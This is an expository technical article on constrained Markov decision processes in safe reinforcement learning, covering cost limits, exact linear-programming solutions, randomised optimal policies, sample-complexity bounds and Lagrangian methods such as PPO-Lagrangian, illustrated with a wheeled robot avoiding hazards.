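# Constrained Markov decision processes in safe reinforcement learning: how the classical methods work, what they observe, and where they generalise poorly

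## Reward, cost and a limit on the total

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can from its environment. Safe reinforcement learning adds requirements about what the agent must avoid. Researchers usually express these requirements as a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. In a CMDP, the environment produces a cost signal as well as a reward, and the agent must keep its expected total cost under a limit that a designer sets. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) traces the formalism to Kallenberg in 1983, Ross in 1985 and Altman in 1999, so it is much older than the deep neural networks that researchers now train with it. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes it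 as still the prevalent formalism in the field.

One example is a small robot with two driven wheels and a third that rolls freely. It has to reach a goal on a floor dotted with hazard zones, circles that it can drive into but should stay out of. It earns a little reward for each bit of progress towards the goal and more for reaching it. The goal then moves to a new place. The set-up follows OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated environments for research on safe reinforcement learning. The simulator shuffles the layout at the start of every run, so the robot cannot rely on a memorised path.

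### States, policies and critics

The *state*, $s$, is everything about the world needed to predict what happens next, given what the agent does. The robot's state consists of its position, heading and speed, and the locations of the goal and the hazards. An *observation*, $o$, is what the agent's sensors report, which may contain less information than the state. An *action*, $a$, is one choice by the agent, here a command to each wheel. The transition function $P(s'|s,a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a starting distribution $\mu$ gives the probability of each first state. An *episode* is one run from start to finish.

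A *policy*, $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent acts. Textbook definitions let it read the state, and $\pi(a|s)$ is then the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$. At each step $t$ the agent receives a reward $R(s_t,a_t)$. The *return* is the sum of these rewards, usually with a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Averaging the return over everything that chance can do gives the score of a policy:

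$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\big]$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest $J_R$. To find it, most algorithms also estimate how good the agent's current state is. The *value function* $V_R^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards if the agent follows $\pi$, and the *action-value function* $Q_R^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi$. The *advantage*, $A_R^\pi(s,a) = Q_R^\pi(s,a) - V_R^\pi(s)$, is how much better $a$ is than what the policy does on average in that state. An algorithm can't compute these functions exactly for a robot with continuous sensors, so it trains a neural network, called a *critic*, to approximate them.

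### The constrained problem

A CMDP adds a cost function $C(s,a)$ and a *cost limit* $d$ to all this. In full it is the tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, R, C, d, \mu, \gamma)$, where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. The expected cumulative cost of a policy has the same form as its expected return, with cost in place of reward:

$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[C(s_0,a_0) + \gamma C(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 C(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\big]$$

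and the problem is

$$\max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) allows any number of cost functions $C_1,\dots,C_m$, each with its own limit $d_i$, but one is enough to explain the idea. Policies that keep to the limit are *feasible*. There may be no feasible policy. For example, a robot that starts inside a hazard zone cannot meet a limit of zero. If feasible policies exist, then under mild technical conditions at least one of the best depends only on the current state, though it may have to choose its actions partly at random.

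The cost function is usually simple. In Safety Gym, the default cost is an indicator equal to 1 for each step the robot spends inside a hazard and 0 otherwise. The suite also has fragile vases, pillars and moving obstacles, and it can report a separate cost for each kind or combine them into one. It does not set a value for $d$, because Ray, Achiam and Amodei, who introduced the suite in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, regard the limit as the system designer's choice.

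The meaning of $d$ depends on the discounting. Ray and colleagues drop the discount in their experiments and add up costs over an episode of fixed length, so $d$ is a number of hazard steps per episode. With a discount of 0.99, a hazard step at time 200 adds only about 0.13 to the total, and $d$ is no longer a count of hazard steps. The examples below use the undiscounted total.

Cost has the same additive form as reward, so every tool for estimating reward has a counterpart for cost. These include $V_C^\pi$, $Q_C^\pi$ and $A_C^\pi$, and a *cost critic* that approximates them. The robot needs a cost critic because an indicator cost stays at 0 until the wheels are over the line, when it is too late to turn. A good cost critic gives a high number for driving straight on and a low one for turning while the hazard is still a metre away. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations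 in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the similarity between reward and cost as one reason the formulation is so popular. If both sums use the same discount, the value of a weighted mixture of reward and cost is the same weighted mixture of their values, so existing methods carry over with little change.

### Why not simply fine the robot?

Instead of using a constraint, a designer could subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every hazard step, but the penalty is hard to choose. Suppose the robot has three options on some floor. It can drive straight through the hazards for a reward of 10 and eight hazard steps, take a detour that clips one hazard zone for a reward of 7 and two hazard steps, or stay put for no reward and no hazard steps. With a penalty of $w$ per hazard step, these options are worth $10 - 8w$, $7 - 2w$ and 0.

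The detour scores highest only if $w$ is between 0.5 and 3.5. At 0.3 the robot takes the short cut, and at 4 it never leaves its starting point. Both thresholds depend on the available routes and their rewards, which the designer does not know before training. Multiplying all rewards by ten changes the range to 5 to 35, so a $w$ of 2, which used to produce the detour, now produces the short cut. A limit of two hazard steps per episode produces the detour at either scale.

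Achiam and colleagues ran into this problem in their Ant-Circle task, where a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but has to stay within a strip narrower than the circle. They trained it with a standard unconstrained algorithm and a fixed penalty on a slightly padded version of the cost. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot pursued reward and incurred very high costs, while with a coefficient of 5 it kept its costs down but never learned to earn any reward. The likely reason for the second result is that an untrained agent incurs penalties long before it finds the reward, so it learns early on to do nothing and never gets past that stage. This is one task in a paper proposing a rival method, but Ray and colleagues cite two other groups that saw similar trouble with fixed trade-offs.

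OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well enough, the car can earn more by accepting occasional collisions. In the constrained version, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate instead of the fine, and the learning algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

A limit also suits most safety requirements. According to Ray and colleagues, there is generally a saturation point below which reducing cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer, and $d$ marks that point. A fixed penalty has no such threshold, so it penalises every hazard step at the same rate, even when the total cost is already below $d$.

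Somebody still has to write the cost function, and critics object that a badly written cost produces an unsafe agent just as a badly written reward does. Ray and colleagues answer that people can teach a system a cost function from human judgements, as they already do with rewards. They also conjecture that a cost function may transfer better between tasks, since a rule against striking people holds whatever the robot is building. But a cost function that remains correct on a new floor does not by itself make the robot's behaviour correct there.

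A CMDP defines which policies are acceptable and which of those is best. It does not specify how the agent should behave while it is still searching for that policy, so formulating a problem as a CMDP does not by itself make training safe.

### What a limit on the expected total leaves open

The constraint $J_C(\pi) \le d$ limits an average over episodes. People who hear that a robot "satisfies its safety constraint" may well assume something stricter, and two stricter-sounding requirements are common in the literature. The first limits the cost of every step, requiring that $C(s_t,a_t) \le \xi$ for all $t$ with probability 1, where $\xi$ is the highest cost allowed at any single step. The second, which control theorists call a joint chance constraint, requires that the probability of the robot entering a hazard at any time in the episode not exceed some small $\delta$. Kushwaha and Biron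 (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, warn that the expected-total constraint is weaker than a hard limit at every step and different in kind from a chance constraint.

A few invented policies for the wheeled robot show how much these limits can differ. Suppose the limit on the expected total is $d = 5$ hazard steps per episode, the chance limit is $\delta = 5\%$, and the every-step limit is $\xi = 0$, which allows no hazard steps.

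| Policy | What happens in 100 episodes | Expected hazard steps (limit 5) | Episodes with any hazard step (limit 5%) | No hazard step ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalling | 90 clean; in 10 the robot stalls in a hazard for 40 steps | 4: met | 10%: broken | broken |
| Clipping | the robot cuts a corner for 4 steps every time | 4: met | 100%: broken | broken |
| Rare long stall | 96 clean; in 4 the robot stalls for 200 steps | 8: broken | 4%: met | broken |

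The stalling policy and the clipping policy both satisfy the CMDP constraint and fail the other two tests. They also have the same $J_C$, so the constraint does not distinguish between them. If the hazard is a wet patch that wears the wheels a little, the two policies are about equally bad. If it is a fire, forty steps in it destroy the robot, but four may be survivable. The rare long stall satisfies the chance constraint but exceeds the limit on the expected total, so neither of these two requirements implies the other. The every-step limit at $\xi = 0$ implies both.

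A limit on expected cost can also enforce a chance constraint. Wachi and colleagues point to an inequality used in earlier work on chance constraints, which says that the probability of at least one violation is never greater than the expected number of violations. A designer who wants at most 5% of episodes to touch a hazard can therefore set $d = 0.05$ and solve an ordinary CMDP. This is more cautious than necessary, because it rules out many policies that the chance constraint would allow, such as one that rarely enters a hazard but stalls there for a long time. The method also needs the undiscounted sum, because discounting can shrink a late violation to almost nothing.

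Other versions fall in between, and Wachi and colleagues set out seven formulations in all. One requires the total to stay under the limit in every episode with probability 1, instead of on average. With $d = 5$, the clipping policy meets this requirement but the stalling policy does not. Another bounds the average cost over the worst tenth of episodes, a measure called conditional value at risk, which is 40 for stalling and 4 for clipping.

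The right requirement depends on the harm. A manipulator arm that exceeds its torque limit once may break permanently, so Kushwaha and colleagues class such cases as instantaneous constraints and note that in practice engineers often enforce them with mechanisms outside the learned policy. A limit on the expected total suits harms that add up and can be averaged, such as wear, energy use or minor bumps. When a CMDP method is described as "safe", the word refers to this limit on average harm unless a further requirement is stated.

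### One policy that reads everything

A CMDP defines reward and cost separately, but the agent that solves it need not treat them separately. In the classical methods, a single policy takes as input the *global observation*, which is everything the agent's sensors report at one step. For the robot, this includes its own motion, the direction of the goal and the nearness of the hazards. The goal readings bear mainly on reward, the hazard readings mainly on cost, and speed on both, but the input doesn't label them, so the network has to learn the difference from the reward and cost signals during training. Having all the readings lets the policy trade reward against cost at every step, for instance by cutting close to a corner when the goal is near and the detour is long. The network may also learn to base its caution on features unrelated to danger, such as where the goal usually lay when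 a hazard was near, and that association could fail to hold on a differently arranged floor. How does using the global observation to choose every action affect whether a single policy stays within the cost limit, both in training and after the environment changes?

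## Solving the problem exactly when the model is known

The constrained problem is easiest to understand when the designer knows every transition probability and there are few enough states and actions to list. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* shows how to turn such a CMDP into a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum of variables under linear equations and inequalities. Standard software solves these programs exactly. Learning methods try to approximate this solution, which has some odd features even when there is nothing to learn.

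### From policies to visit counts

Searching directly over policies is awkward because expected reward and expected cost are not linear in the policy's probabilities. Suppose a robot turns left at a junction with probability $p$, and only the left branch leads to a second junction, where it drives through a hazard with probability $q$. The expected number of hazard crossings is $pq$. Longer episodes multiply more probabilities together, and a linear program cannot handle such products.

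Altman's method replaces the probabilities with visit counts. The *occupancy measure* of a policy is

$$x(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a \mid \pi),$$

the expected discounted number of times that the policy visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. In the example, the number of crossings at the second junction becomes a single variable, and the expected cost is proportional to it. The same works for any CMDP. Multiplying each visit count by the reward for that state and action, and adding up, gives $J_R(\pi)$, and doing this with costs gives $J_C(\pi)$.

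The counts also have to be consistent with the way the environment moves. A robot cannot visit a room a hundred times if it only enters it twice and leaves at once. The linear program therefore includes one flow constraint per state:

$$\max_{x \ge 0} \; \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x(s,a) = \mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,x(s',a') \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

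$$\text{and} \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,C(s,a) \le d.$$

The left side of the flow constraint is the total number of visits to $s$. The right side is the probability of starting in $s$ plus the discounted number of transitions into $s$. The last line is the cost limit, and a problem with several costs has one such line for each.

Once the solver has found the best $x$, the policy follows by division:

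$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x(s,a')}.$$

If the robot is expected to visit a state 8 times and turn left on 6 of those visits, it should turn left there with probability 0.75. In a state it never visits, it can take any action. A policy that remembers its past also produces visit counts that satisfy the flow constraints, so dividing those counts in the same way gives a memoryless policy with the same expected reward and cost. An optimal policy for a CMDP therefore needs only the current state. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* (Altman, 1994) established this even for countably infinite sets of states.

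Many authors multiply $x$ by $1-\gamma$ so that the counts add up to 1. The limit $d$ must then be multiplied by $1-\gamma$ too. Kushwaha and colleagues scale $x$ but not $d$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ a program copied from their formulas would allow a hundred times the intended cost.

### Two routes and a coin

The smallest interesting case has one junction and two routes. The fast route earns 10 at a cost of 4, the slow route earns 6 at no cost, and the limit is 1. The episode ends when the robot arrives. With $x_f$ and $x_s$ for the expected number of times the robot takes each route, the program is

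$$\max \; 10x_f + 6x_s \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_f + x_s = 1, \quad 4x_f \le 1, \quad x_f, x_s \ge 0.$$

The fast route gives more reward, so the solver raises $x_f$ to 0.25, the largest value the cost limit allows. The robot should therefore take the fast route a quarter of the time. Its expected reward is $0.25 \times 10 + 0.75 \times 6 = 7$, and its expected cost is $0.25 \times 4 = 1$.

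The average cost is 1, but three in four episodes cost nothing and one in four costs 4, which is four times the limit. If the designer required every episode to stay within the limit, as in the stricter formulation from Wachi and colleagues' survey, the robot would always take the slow route and earn 6, losing the extra unit of reward that comes entirely from episodes that exceed the limit.

A fleet of 100 robots would have the same average reward and cost if 25 of them always took the fast route and the other 75 never did, but those 25 would exceed the limit on every trip.

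### Why the best policy may need to randomise

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that never randomises, because the agent can always pick one of the best actions in each state. A cost limit changes this, because the best mixture of actions can meet the limit exactly when no fixed choice does. At the junction, always taking the fast route breaks the limit, while always taking the slow route leaves some of the permitted cost unused. For any limit $d$ between 0 and 4, the best probability of taking the fast route is $d/4$ and the expected reward is $6 + d$. Each extra unit of permitted cost therefore adds one unit of reward, and this rate is the Lagrange multiplier of the problem.

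The optimum can be randomised even with a single constraint, as at the junction, although Kushwaha and colleagues associate randomised optima with multiple constraints. The number of constraints limits how much randomising the robot needs. If a linear program has a solution, it has one with no more nonzero variables than constraints, not counting the requirement that variables be nonnegative. With $S$ states there are $S$ flow constraints and one cost constraint, so $S+1$ nonzero visit counts are enough. Each state the robot visits needs at least one nonzero count, for the action taken there. That leaves at most one spare, so the robot needs to mix two actions in at most one state. With $K$ cost constraints there are at most $K$ spares.

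*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Ross, 1989) proves the corresponding result for long-run averages, that an agent with $K$ constraints never needs to randomise in more than $K$ states. The proof assumes that every deterministic policy leads to a single set of states that the process keeps revisiting. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996) shows that in discounted problems with countably many states, an optimal policy needs at most $K$ more actions than a policy that never randomises. A robot with a million states and one constraint may therefore need to randomise in only one of them.

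An agent can sometimes randomise once at the start of an episode instead of during it. *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, by Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, studies when the visit counts of a randomised policy are a weighted average of the counts of non-randomised policies. When they are, the agent can draw one of those policies at the start and follow it throughout. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* gives another linear program that computes optimal mixtures of this kind. The individual policies in the mixture need not satisfy the limit.

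### Why the starting distribution matters

In an ordinary MDP, one deterministic policy is best from every starting state, as the post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains. An agent can work out the best action in a room without considering how often it will start there. In a CMDP, the cost limit applies to an average over all starts, so the cost incurred in one part of the environment affects how much is acceptable in another.

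Suppose some episodes start at the junction and the rest start in a yard with only one way out. The limit on the average over all episodes is still 1. The best choice at the junction then depends on how often the robot starts in the yard and what leaving it costs:

| Episodes starting at the junction | Cost of each yard episode | Best probability of the fast route | Expected cost if every episode later starts at the junction |
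|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | no yard episodes | 0.25 | 1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 20% | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, harmless yard episodes free up some of the limit, so the robot can take the fast route twice as often. In the third, the junction is so rare that the robot can always take the fast route and still average only 0.8. In the last, the yard uses up the whole limit, so the robot must always drive slowly at the junction.

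The final column shows what happens if the robot keeps its policy after the starting distribution changes. The policy in the third row was optimal and within the limit, but its cost is now four times the limit. The hazards and routes are unchanged, the solver made no error, and the robot recognises the junction perfectly. A policy can therefore fail to generalise even when its training and its representation of the environment are sound, and better perception alone cannot fix that kind of failure.

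### When a good plan looks wrong midway

Dynamic programming, the usual way to solve an ordinary MDP, relies on *Bellman's principle*: a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it can reach. In *On constrained Markov decision processes*, Haviv (1996) showed that a CMDP can have a unique optimal policy that violates this principle.

*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) reproduces his example. The process starts in state $x$, and the expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%. With probability one half, the process enters a region it can never leave, where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches state $y$, where the agent chooses between two actions. Action $a$ leads to a region that earns \$10 per step, and action $b$ leads to one that earns \$20 per step,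 with 10% of the time spent in bad states.

Planning from $x$, the agent has to choose $a$, because choosing $b$ would make the expected share of time in bad states 15%, the average of 20% and 10%, which exceeds the limit of 12.5%. An agent that started at $y$ under the same limit would choose $b$, because its expected share would be only 10%. Once the process reaches $y$, it can no longer enter the first region, but the agent that planned from $x$ still has to count the time it might have spent there, so it can't choose the better action.

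Chong and colleagues argue that Bellman's principle still holds if the limit changes along the way. Half of the runs enter the first region, at 20% each, which uses 10 of the 12.5 percentage points allowed. Only half of the runs reach $y$, so the remaining 2.5 points allow 5% in each of them. With that limit at $y$, action $a$ is optimal after all.

The adjusted limit can also become looser, which is more worrying for safety. In another of their examples, a person wants to spend at most 30% of the time broke, in expectation, and has a tiny chance of winning the lottery. Without a win, buying a yacht would leave them broke 40% of the time, so they can't buy it. After a win, the best policy is to squander everything, because winning is so rare that going broke afterwards hardly changes the average. A limit on expected cost likewise allows a robot to incur high costs in rare situations, including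 ones that become common after deployment.

Haviv proposes requiring the limit to hold in every run with probability 1. This stops the lottery winner from squandering the money, but no policy satisfies it in Haviv's own example, because half the runs enter the 20% region whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues instead propose separate limits on the regions that the agent's decisions can affect, and no limit on the first region. The agent then chooses $b$ whether it plans from $x$ or from $y$. This works well when someone can list the regions in advance, which is harder on a floor where the hazards move.

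The problem also arises outside contrived examples. *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that tasks of reaching a target while avoiding unsafe states have the structure of Haviv's example by definition, since the process can end in either the target or the unsafe set. The linear program is still correct here because it optimises the whole plan from the start. An agent that solves the problem again partway through, using the original limit, may get a different answer. To replan consistently, it has to know what allowance the original plan left for its current state, which is not the same as the budget remaining in the current episode.

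### What the program needs

The linear program requires a list of states and the transition probabilities, which appear in every flow constraint. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the program as efficient for moderate numbers of states and actions but not directly applicable to large problems. Rounding ten of a robot's sensor readings to ten levels each gives ten billion states, each with its own flow constraint. Altman's 1994 paper gives finite approximations for countably infinite problems, but a finite approximation of a robot's world can still be far too large to solve.

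The linear program also assumes that the agent can identify its state at every step, which real sensors may not allow. If two corridors look the same to a robot's sensors but only one leads to a hazard, the linear program can assign a different action to each. The robot can't follow that plan because it doesn't know which corridor it is in. Forcing the policy to act identically in both would require equal ratios of visit counts, which is generally not a linear constraint.

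### The price of not knowing the model

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent has to estimate them from experience. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) calculate how many episodes are enough. Their agent knows the reward and cost functions, which lie between 0 and 1 at each step. It repeatedly estimates the transition probabilities, approximately solves the constrained problem in the estimated model, and uses the resulting policy to collect more data.

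They consider two goals. Under *relaxed feasibility*, the final policy may earn up to $\varepsilon$ less than the best feasible policy and exceed the cost limit by up to $\varepsilon$. Under *strict feasibility*, it may still fall short on reward by $\varepsilon$, but its expected cost may not exceed the limit at all. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the numbers of episodes are

$$\text{relaxed: } \frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{strict: } \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2 \zeta^2}.$$

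Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in an episode. The *Slater constant* $\zeta$ is the limit minus the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve. In the two-route problem it is 1, because the slow route has zero cost and the limit is 1. A small $\zeta$ means even the lowest-cost policy only just satisfies the limit.

The relaxed bound matches the known lower bound for ordinary MDPs, so a cost limit adds little to the difficulty of learning if small violations are acceptable. Requiring strict feasibility multiplies the number of episodes by $H^2/\zeta^2$. With 1,000 states, 5 actions, 100 steps and $\varepsilon = 5$, the relaxed formula gives 200 million episodes. The strict formula gives 20 billion if $\zeta = 10$ and 2 trillion if $\zeta = 1$. These figures omit the constants and describe the worst case, so they do not predict how many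 episodes a particular robot would need, but the ratio between them shows how much a narrow margin can increase the number of episodes.

The extra factor comes from the safety margin the agent needs. Since its cost estimates contain errors, it aims for a tighter limit, $d - \Delta$. Tightening the limit can reduce the reward by as much as $H\Delta/\zeta$, so $\Delta$ must be about $\varepsilon\zeta/H$ to keep the loss below about $\varepsilon$. The agent must then estimate costs to within $\Delta$ instead of $\varepsilon$. The number of episodes needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, which produces the factor $H^2/\zeta^2$.

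No algorithm can avoid this in general. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, proved a matching lower bound for discounted problems, even when the learner can use a simulator to sample the outcome of any action in any state. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds the same $1/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ growth for long-run averages.

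The strict algorithm also takes $\zeta$ as an input, which an agent in an unknown environment would not normally know. Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate it to within a factor of two with extra simulator samples. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) reports that $\zeta$ is hard to estimate in practice, but that any positive lower bound on it can be used instead, although this requires more samples.

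"Zero violation" in these results describes only the expected cost of the policy the algorithm returns at the end. The policies the agent tries while learning can exceed the limit even in expectation, and cautious policies can offset costly ones in Liu and colleagues' measure of total violation. Their bounds also grow in proportion to $S$, so they are uninformative for a robot with continuous sensors, and the authors leave the extension to neural networks and other function approximators to future work.

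## Pricing the cost with a Lagrange multiplier

The linear program requires every transition probability, and a robot that learns from experience doesn't have them. Most learning methods go back to penalizing the robot for each hazard step, but they adjust the penalty, called the *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$, until the average cost meets the limit. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, lists versions of six standard algorithms that work this way.

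### From a limit to a price

The *Lagrangian* combines reward, cost and limit in one expression:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

We can think of this as a game in which an agent first picks $\pi$ to maximize $L$, and an opponent then picks $\lambda$ to minimize it. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and the opponent can lower $L$ without bound by raising $\lambda$. If the policy is within the limit, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves $J_R(\pi)$. The agent therefore has to solve the original constrained problem.

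Learning methods reverse the order, so that the agent responds to a price it already knows:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; L(\pi,\lambda).$$

This is the *dual problem*. For a given $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ does not depend on the policy, so the agent only has to maximise $J_R - \lambda J_C$. That is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of $R - \lambda C$ at each step. Minimising over $\lambda$ is easier still, because there is only one multiplier per constraint and the function is convex.

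The slope of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(J_C - d)$. Stepping against it gives the update

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises while the robot is over the limit and falls while it is under. The maximum with 0 prevents the price from turning into a payment for driving into hazards.

### One training cycle of PPO-Lagrangian

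PPO-Lagrangian adds this update to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that improves a neural-network policy in small steps. The settings below come from *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), which used PPO-Lagrangian in Safety Gymnasium, a newer suite in the style of Safety Gym.

Each cycle starts with the current policy controlling the robot for 20,000 steps. The algorithm records each observation, action, reward and cost, and averages the total cost per episode to estimate $J_C$. It then trains a reward critic and a cost critic on the recorded steps. It estimates the advantages $A_R$ and $A_C$ by comparing what followed each action with what the critics predicted.

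Next it merges them into a mixed advantage,

$$A_\lambda(s,a) = A_R(s,a) - \lambda\,A_C(s,a),$$

often divided by $1+\lambda$ so that a high price doesn't cause huge updates. PPO makes actions with a positive mixed advantage more likely and the others less likely. It also removes any gain from moving an action's probability more than 20% away from its value when the robot collected the data.

Suppose that driving straight past a hazard has a reward advantage of 0.5 and a cost advantage of 2. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the mixed advantage is 0.3, and the robot learns to drive straight on more often. At $\lambda = 0.5$ it is −0.5, and the robot learns to do so less often.

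The cycle ends with an update to the multiplier $\lambda$. If the robot averaged 60 hazard steps against a limit of 25, a step size of 0.01 raises $\lambda$ by 0.35. The next cycle starts with the new policy and multiplier.

The critics estimate reward and cost separately, but the policy learns from a single number for each action that combines them. A low number can mean slow progress or a nearby hazard. The multiplier $\lambda$ is also the same in every state. When training ends, the algorithm discards $\lambda$, and only its effect on the network's weights remains, so $\lambda$ can't increase if the robot later moves to a floor with twice as many hazards.

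The updates to the policy and to the multiplier $\lambda$ may use different measures of cost. Spoor and colleagues discount cost by 0.99 per step in the critic but set cost limits as high as 400. With a cost of at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the limit must apply to the undiscounted total. The policy update therefore gives little weight to hazards far in the future that count in full in the update to $\lambda$.

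*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) was an early deep learning method of this kind, designed to replace the hand-picked penalty with a learned one. It subtracts the cost, multiplied by $\lambda$, from the reward before training, so a single critic can learn the combined signal. However, the critic's past estimates become wrong whenever $\lambda$ changes, whereas separate reward and cost critics can be recombined for any $\lambda$. The convergence argument relies on $\lambda$ changing slowly enough for the policy and critic to adapt.

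Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, object that such methods penalise only the cost incurred so far and overlook future violations. This seems too strong, because the critic estimates the sum of future penalised rewards. If the critic is accurate, a hazard ahead lowers the value of driving towards it.

### A price that never settles

In the junction example from the exact solution, the fast route earns 10 at a cost of 4, the slow route earns 6 at no cost, and the cost limit is 1. The best policy takes the fast route a quarter of the time. Suppose the robot always finds the best policy for the current $\lambda$, which starts at 0, with $\eta = 0.25$ and ties going to the slow route. The fast route is worth $10 - 4\lambda$ and the slow route is worth 6.

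| $\lambda$ | Worth of fast route | Worth of slow route | Policy | Expected cost | Next $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | always fast | 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 6 | always fast | 4 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 6 | always slow | 0 | 1.25 |
| 1.25 | 5 | 6 | always slow | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 6 | 6 | always slow (tie) | 0 | 0.75 |

From then on, $\lambda$ repeats the cycle 0.75, 1.5, 1.25, 1.0. In each cycle the robot uses the fast policy once and the slow policy three times, for an average reward of 7 and an average cost of 1. These are the optimal values, but neither policy achieves them on its own. If training stops at a random step, there is a one in four chance that the deployed robot always takes the fast route, and each trip then has a cost of four times the limit. Otherwise it always takes the slow route and gets a reward of 6.

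A smaller step size doesn't help. With $\eta = 0.025$, $\lambda$ stays between 0.975 and 1.05, but every fourth policy still takes only the fast route. The engineer could save all four policies and draw one at random before each trip, but with large neural networks this means storing and testing many policies.

The scale of the rewards also affects how much unsafe behaviour occurs before the robot reaches the right policy. If the designer makes every reward ten times larger, the Lagrange multiplier at which the routes tie rises from 1 to 10. At the original step size, the robot then goes through 14 all-fast policies before its first slow one, instead of two. The limit still determines the right final policy.

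### What zero duality gap guarantees

For any multiplier $\lambda \geq 0$, the highest value of the Lagrangian is at least as large as the reward of the best feasible policy. The *duality gap* is the smallest difference between the two over all such $\lambda$. At the junction, the Lagrangian is $10 - 3\lambda$ for the fast route and $6 + \lambda$ for the slow one. The larger of these is lowest at $\lambda = 1$, where both equal 7. The best feasible policy also has a reward of 7, so the gap is zero.

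Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the same holds for discounted CMDPs in general. Their proof requires bounded rewards and costs, and at least one policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit. This second requirement, *Slater's condition*, means that the Slater constant $\zeta$ is above zero. The agent must also be free to choose any probability distribution over actions in each state.

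The result is surprising because expected reward is not a concave function of the policy's probabilities, and such problems usually have a duality gap. The proof avoids this difficulty by using visit counts. Let $P(d)$ be the highest reward possible under limit $d$, and take the best policies for two different limits. The average of their visit counts belongs to a third policy, whose reward and cost lie halfway between theirs. So $P$ at the halfway limit is at least the average of $P$ at the original two limits, which makes $P$ concave. A concave curve never rises above its tangent, and the slope of the tangent at $d$ is the multiplier that closes the gap. At the junction this slope is 1.

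Neural networks can represent only some policies. If a network can match any policy to within $\varepsilon$ in total probability in every state, Paternain and colleagues show that the dual value falls short of the true optimum by no more than

$$\big(B_R + \lambda_\varepsilon B_C\big)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_R$ and $B_C$ bound the reward and cost per step and $\lambda_\varepsilon$ is the best price for a slightly tighter limit. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the last factor is $100\varepsilon$, so small errors in the policy can add up over a long horizon. They also acknowledge that networks in common use output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution, and so cannot match every policy. Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal (2023), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, state outright that strong duality, another name for a zero gap,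 does not hold for general parametrised policies. A robot that cannot randomise shows why. At the junction, the best it can do within the limit is 6, while the dual value is still 7.

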